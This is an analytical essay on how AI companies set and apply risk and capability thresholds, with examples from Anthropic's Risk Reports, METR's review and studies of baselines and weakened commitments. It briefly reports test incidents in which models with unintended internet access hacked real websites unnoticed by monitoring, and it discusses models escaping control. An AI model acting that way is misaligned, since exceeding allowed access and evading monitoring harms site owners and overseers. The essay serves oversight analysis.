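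In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for AI research "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because, under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of progress counts whether the company has observed it or only expects it.

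Acting on a forecast gives a company time to prepare safeguards. But it also makes the threshold less like a pass-or-fail test of the model, because the company has to predict the pace of its own research and judge how much of it comes from AI. This mostly removes the supposed advantage of capability thresholds, that anyone with access to a model can check them.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes the companies' thresholds seriously but no longer literally. thezvi expects a company to change or work around a threshold if its model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it falls short of the threshold. If so, companies already override their capability thresholds with an unstated judgement of risk. This may lead to good decisions, and thezvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have both made seemingly good release decisions so far.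 But it removes much of the point of fixing thresholds in advance, which is to stop a company from rationalising a convenient answer under pressure.

### Residual risk in the 2026 reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most likely place to find a number for residual risk. When Anthropic introduced them in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are in words, not numbers. For example, the report describes the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends) as "low", and unknown severe misalignment across a wide range of situations as "very unlikely".

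The argument behind these ratings has the structure of a calculation. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known problems, unknown problems that appear in many situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular ones. It then breaks down the risk from each kind:

risk = chance that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

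Descriptions such as "very unlikely" can cover very different levels of risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a severe hidden problem, a 5% chance that such a problem would lead to a catastrophe without safeguards, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk of catastrophe is then 1 in 10,000. If the three figures are 3%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 15 in 10,000. Someone could reasonably call the hidden problem "very unlikely" in both cases, but only the first case would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

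Thezvi accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because there is no clear way to measure its parts. There is some evidence for individual steps. Thezvi reports that in one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, or about one incident per 47,000 occasions. This rate is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, since these were tests and the incidents may have had a common cause. But Anthropic noticed the incidents only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI, which is useful evidence about how often its monitoring might miss a problem.

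The ratings can change in response to evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument still supported "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Treating uncertainty as a reason for caution is sensible and resembles the safety buffers in the Oxford memo. But Anthropic's policy attaches no particular consequence to either rating. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable given the benefits.

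Part of the uncertainty comes from the tests. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, a stronger model kept for internal use, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in capability. One test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers still showed a difference, with Model 2 scoring 62.8% and Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released, scoring 50.3%. To use such a score in a two-tier scheme, Anthropic would also need to estimate how much more dangerous a model becomes when its score rises by 12.5 percentage points.

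One of these ratings, in Anthropic's February report, was that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined that section with access to additional unpublished material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence for the claims Anthropic based on it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

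## What makes a risk threshold decorative, and what could prevent it?

METR could find the gaps in Anthropic's argument because Anthropic had written it down. A maximum probability would have given METR something more definite to check. But a published risk threshold is decorative if the company makes the same decisions it would have made without one. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest.

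### Choosing the capability threshold first

A developer that adopts a risk threshold today usually already has capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues describe companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve companies had shown in advance that its capability thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below a stated tolerance. Analysts who calculate the risk at an existing capability threshold therefore know beforehand which result would let the developer keep it.

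In the invented cyber example, the limit on added risk was 1 percentage point a year, and with 20 expected attempts a year, the capability threshold was a test score of 50%. Suppose the developer had already announced a threshold of 60%. Its analysts would find that a model scoring 60% adds 2.4 points, and would probably recheck their assumptions. If they decided that only 8 attempts a year were realistic, the added risk would fall to 0.96 points, and the announced threshold would seem to follow from the limit. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people tend to recheck results that surprise them and accept results that suit their plans.

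The obvious remedy is to publish the derivation, so that readers can judge the choices behind the threshold. The cyber analysis by Anterola and colleagues, for example, includes two figures for cybercrime damage. It starts from about $500 billion a year globally, an estimate that combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with figures on security spending. It also gives the $16.6 billion in losses that the FBI recorded in 2024 from people who filed complaints. If the harm that AI adds scales with the baseline, a company that started from the FBI's figure would estimate that a model like Mythos Preview adds about $2.3 billion in damage a year instead of $68 billion. That still exceeds the $1 billion limit, but safeguards could meet the limit while letting through about 44% of the misuse that public access would create, instead of 1.5%. Anterola and colleagues treat the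 FBI's figure as a lower bound and warn that a threshold based on it would understate the harm.

A published derivation can still rest on weak inputs, such as the team's own assumptions in this case. Publication takes staff time and gives critics a list of assumptions to attack, and a company may have to keep the most sensitive steps confidential. Publication works best before the company knows how its next model scores, because the company could fit a later derivation to the results.

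### Moving the pressure to the estimate

A company that sets its risk threshold in advance can't argue after building a model that a higher level of risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues see this as an advantage, but add that it strengthens the incentive to estimate a lower risk. Estimates involve so much judgement that a company can get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

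Small adjustments are enough to bring an estimate under the limit, because a risk model multiplies the figures for its steps. The imagined developer has a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and an estimate of 1 in 2,000, so it needs a fivefold reduction. If the estimate is the product of five figures, lowering each by 28% brings it to about 1 in 10,300 (0.72⁵ ≈ 0.19). Experts can easily disagree by more than that about a single step, so no individual change would look suspicious. The incentive to lower the estimate is less obvious if the company uses the limit only to set capability thresholds, but it remains, because a lower estimate still leads to a laxer threshold.

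Koessler and colleagues suggest using separate assessors for each step of an attack. This would make it harder to steer the result deliberately, but it would not remove a shared bias. If all five assessors work for the company and each gives a probability that is 28% too low, the combined estimate is still five times too low. The company would also still choose the steps, and leaving out a whole route to an attack lowers the result even if every figure is honest.

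Koessler and colleagues offer no evidence that splitting the work makes estimates of AI risk less biased. Splitting it also makes the work more complicated, because the chance of success at each step depends on what the attacker has achieved so far, so the assessors need a shared description of the attacker's progress. And it requires more experts, who are scarce, as SaferAI found when it recruited for its ransomware study.

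Outside estimates address the bias more directly, and METR's review of Anthropic's report is some evidence that outsiders catch weak arguments. But companies had promised little outside scrutiny by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic's roughly yearly outside reviews covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Reviewers who check only procedure could confirm that a company had estimated its risk and not notice that every figure was 28% too low. No company promised that external evaluators could write their reports independently and without suppression.

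Outside reviewers need access to confidential material, and their work can delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI companies, warns that even larger companies that can afford thorough audits might find them too burdensome. Independent experts also disagree widely, so a company that picks its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the reviewer.

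### Considering the number and proceeding anyway

A duty to take a risk estimate into account requires a company to consider the number but not to act on it. Suppose the imagined developer's estimate is 1 in 3,000, about three times its limit. The developer could record that it had considered the difference, judged the estimate unreliable and the model's benefits large, and decided to go ahead. That would fulfill the duty, and it could do the same if the estimate were 1 in 30.

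GovAI accepts some of this in its principle of "inform, not determine" because the estimates are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues list other considerations that will affect a release, including the company's legal liability and reputation, and whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. Nobody has assigned weights to these, so a company can nearly always find one that favours going ahead. Safety frameworks leave companies similar discretion. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for pausing development, and in August 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments.

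A rule can require a company to respond to a risk estimate without making the estimate decisive. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies also compare their risk estimates directly with the limit before major decisions. If the estimate exceeds it, the company might have to inform its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto, or run further tests with outside evaluators. This check is a backstop for capability thresholds that were wrong from the start or have become outdated. It would catch the imagined developer's last-minute decision to publish its model's weights, which raised the risk without changing any test score.

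Support for direct checks comes mainly from other industries. Most of them compare risk with a limit in this way, but they have better data. In AI, an estimate ten times too high would flag a model whose true risk was a fifth of the limit. Such a false alarm would lead to a board meeting or some extra testing, not a cancelled release, so a company can tolerate a few. But a board that sees too many will start approving flagged models routinely.

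Missed dangers are a more serious problem. If the direct check uses the same risk model as the capability threshold, an underestimate of the number of attackers will make the AI system look safe by both measures. Separate analysts would therefore have to do the check and produce a full risk estimate for each major release, which is the difficult work that companies adopted capability thresholds to avoid.

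### Leaving the calculation alone

A company may derive its capability threshold properly and then never repeat the calculation. If the number of attempts in the cyber example later doubled, a model scoring 50% would still pass the company's test while adding about twice the risk the limit allows.

Most companies don't commit to gathering the information they would need to notice this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored ten of the twelve companies at 10% or less for monitoring outside conditions, such as attackers' abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks differ in how often companies evaluate their models and in the buffers they leave below their thresholds. A company that tests rarely needs a larger buffer, because more can change between tests.

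Recalculating on fixed dates and after specified events would help. A company could recalculate every six months, as often as Microsoft has committed to re-evaluating its models, and after a serious incident or the discovery of a new way around its safeguards. The fixed dates matter because a company might decide that no event was serious enough to require recalculation. A company can complete the EU code's yearly review without recalculating anything. The best evidence for recalculation comes from drinking water, where new infection data made the treatment requirement almost 50 times stricter under the same health target.

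Recalculation takes expert time, and every revision is also a chance to loosen a commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. In their published accounts of eight of the revisions, companies did not properly identify 64% of the material changes, and they missed 30% altogether. They were also more likely to leave out weakened commitments than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example of a twofold speedup from its threshold for AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

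The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The EU code and California's law both require companies to explain their revisions, but neither requires such a list. Producing one would take little work. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, though not of the largest one. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full, the markup showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries properly identified only three. In a two-tier scheme, the list should also include changes to the risk estimates, so readers can tell whether new evidence justifies a looser threshold.

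### Raising the baseline

A limit on marginal risk also becomes less effective if the baseline keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares two approaches. A static standard refers to a fixed point in time, such as 2023. It is a clear benchmark, but it doesn't account for changes unrelated to AI, and a company that keeps to it may fall behind less careful competitors. A marginal assessment measures only what a model adds to what is already possible. It adjusts to such changes, but it allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. An irresponsible company can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

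These labels are slightly confusing, because a company can measure marginal risk against a fixed baseline too. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) instead distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

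Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe was 1% before modern AI, each new model adds 0.4 percentage points, and a company may release a model if it adds no more than 0.5 points.

| Models released | Total yearly risk | Added by the latest model (points) | Added since the pre-AI baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

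Every release passes with a post-AI baseline, even though the risk is five times its original level after the tenth, whereas the second release fails with the pre-AI baseline. A limit on relative increases would also let risk accumulate, since ten increases of 20% would multiply it by 6.2.

A fixed baseline prevents this only if the company counts the risk from all models together. Otherwise the company would assess each model's 0.4 points separately, and all ten would pass.

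The marginal risk from one developer can also be small because the total risk is already so high. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the concept of marginal risk as a way to justify unacceptable risks. A commenter there imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2%, but it would still be 96% without one of them, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points. If each had a 1% chance instead, the total would be about 3%, and each would add about a third of that.

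Some companies have allowed competitors' behaviour to affect their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without comparable protections. Both companies promised to remain more protective than that competitor, but this promise sets no minimum, because the competitor could weaken its safeguards again.

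Their justification was that weaker safeguards would hardly raise the total risk if a similar unprotected model already existed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues argue that for misuse this holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The justification is even less likely to hold for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. A company would also have to judge its competitor's model and safeguards correctly, even though it may be unsure about its own. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

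A post-AI baseline is still appropriate for models whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends it for these models because one that only repeats what cheap tools already offer adds little risk. Developers could then concentrate their testing on releases that go beyond existing models. But the framework cautions that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm a model could do later.

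Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A company that already has the estimates would need little extra work to report the added risk against both baselines instead of one. Obeying a limit based on the fixed baseline would be a much greater burden, because the company might have to hold back a product over risks its competitors had created. Its customers, and any attackers among them, could then switch to those competitors.

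Williams, Dreksler and colleagues mention a stricter rule in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. AI companies have no regulator that enforces a shared limit of this kind. Anterola and colleagues' common minimum thresholds would reduce the pressure to copy the least careful company, but enforcing them would require an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

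### Is a number with little force better than none?

Companies have adopted few of these remedies, so a risk threshold published today would probably do little to constrain the company that published it. Publishing one may still be worthwhile because it makes the accepted risk public. If a company said it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year, people could object without understanding its capability tests, and researchers could compare the limit with their own estimates. A number is also harder to weaken quietly than a word like "substantially", which a company can reinterpret without changing the text. When Google DeepMind deleted "2x", readers could see the change.

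The opposite view is that such a number misleads. Someone who reads that a company limits a risk to 1 in 10,000 a year may assume that the company can measure and control the risk. Forecasts of a major epidemic, for example, differ far too much to support that confidence. The word "acceptable" is at least obviously vague. False reassurance would do the most harm if it persuaded a regulator to demand less, and the American nuclear safety goals show that people can use a risk limit to argue against further requirements.

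Which effect is stronger depends on what the company publishes with the number. From a limit alone, readers learn only what risk the company says it would accept. If the company also published its range of estimates, and these ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, few readers would mistake the limit for a measurement. If it published a record of the times it went ahead despite an estimate above the limit, readers could see how much the limit affected its decisions. Even without this information, a stated limit is worth having because people can dispute it, but a regulator should not relax any other requirement in return.
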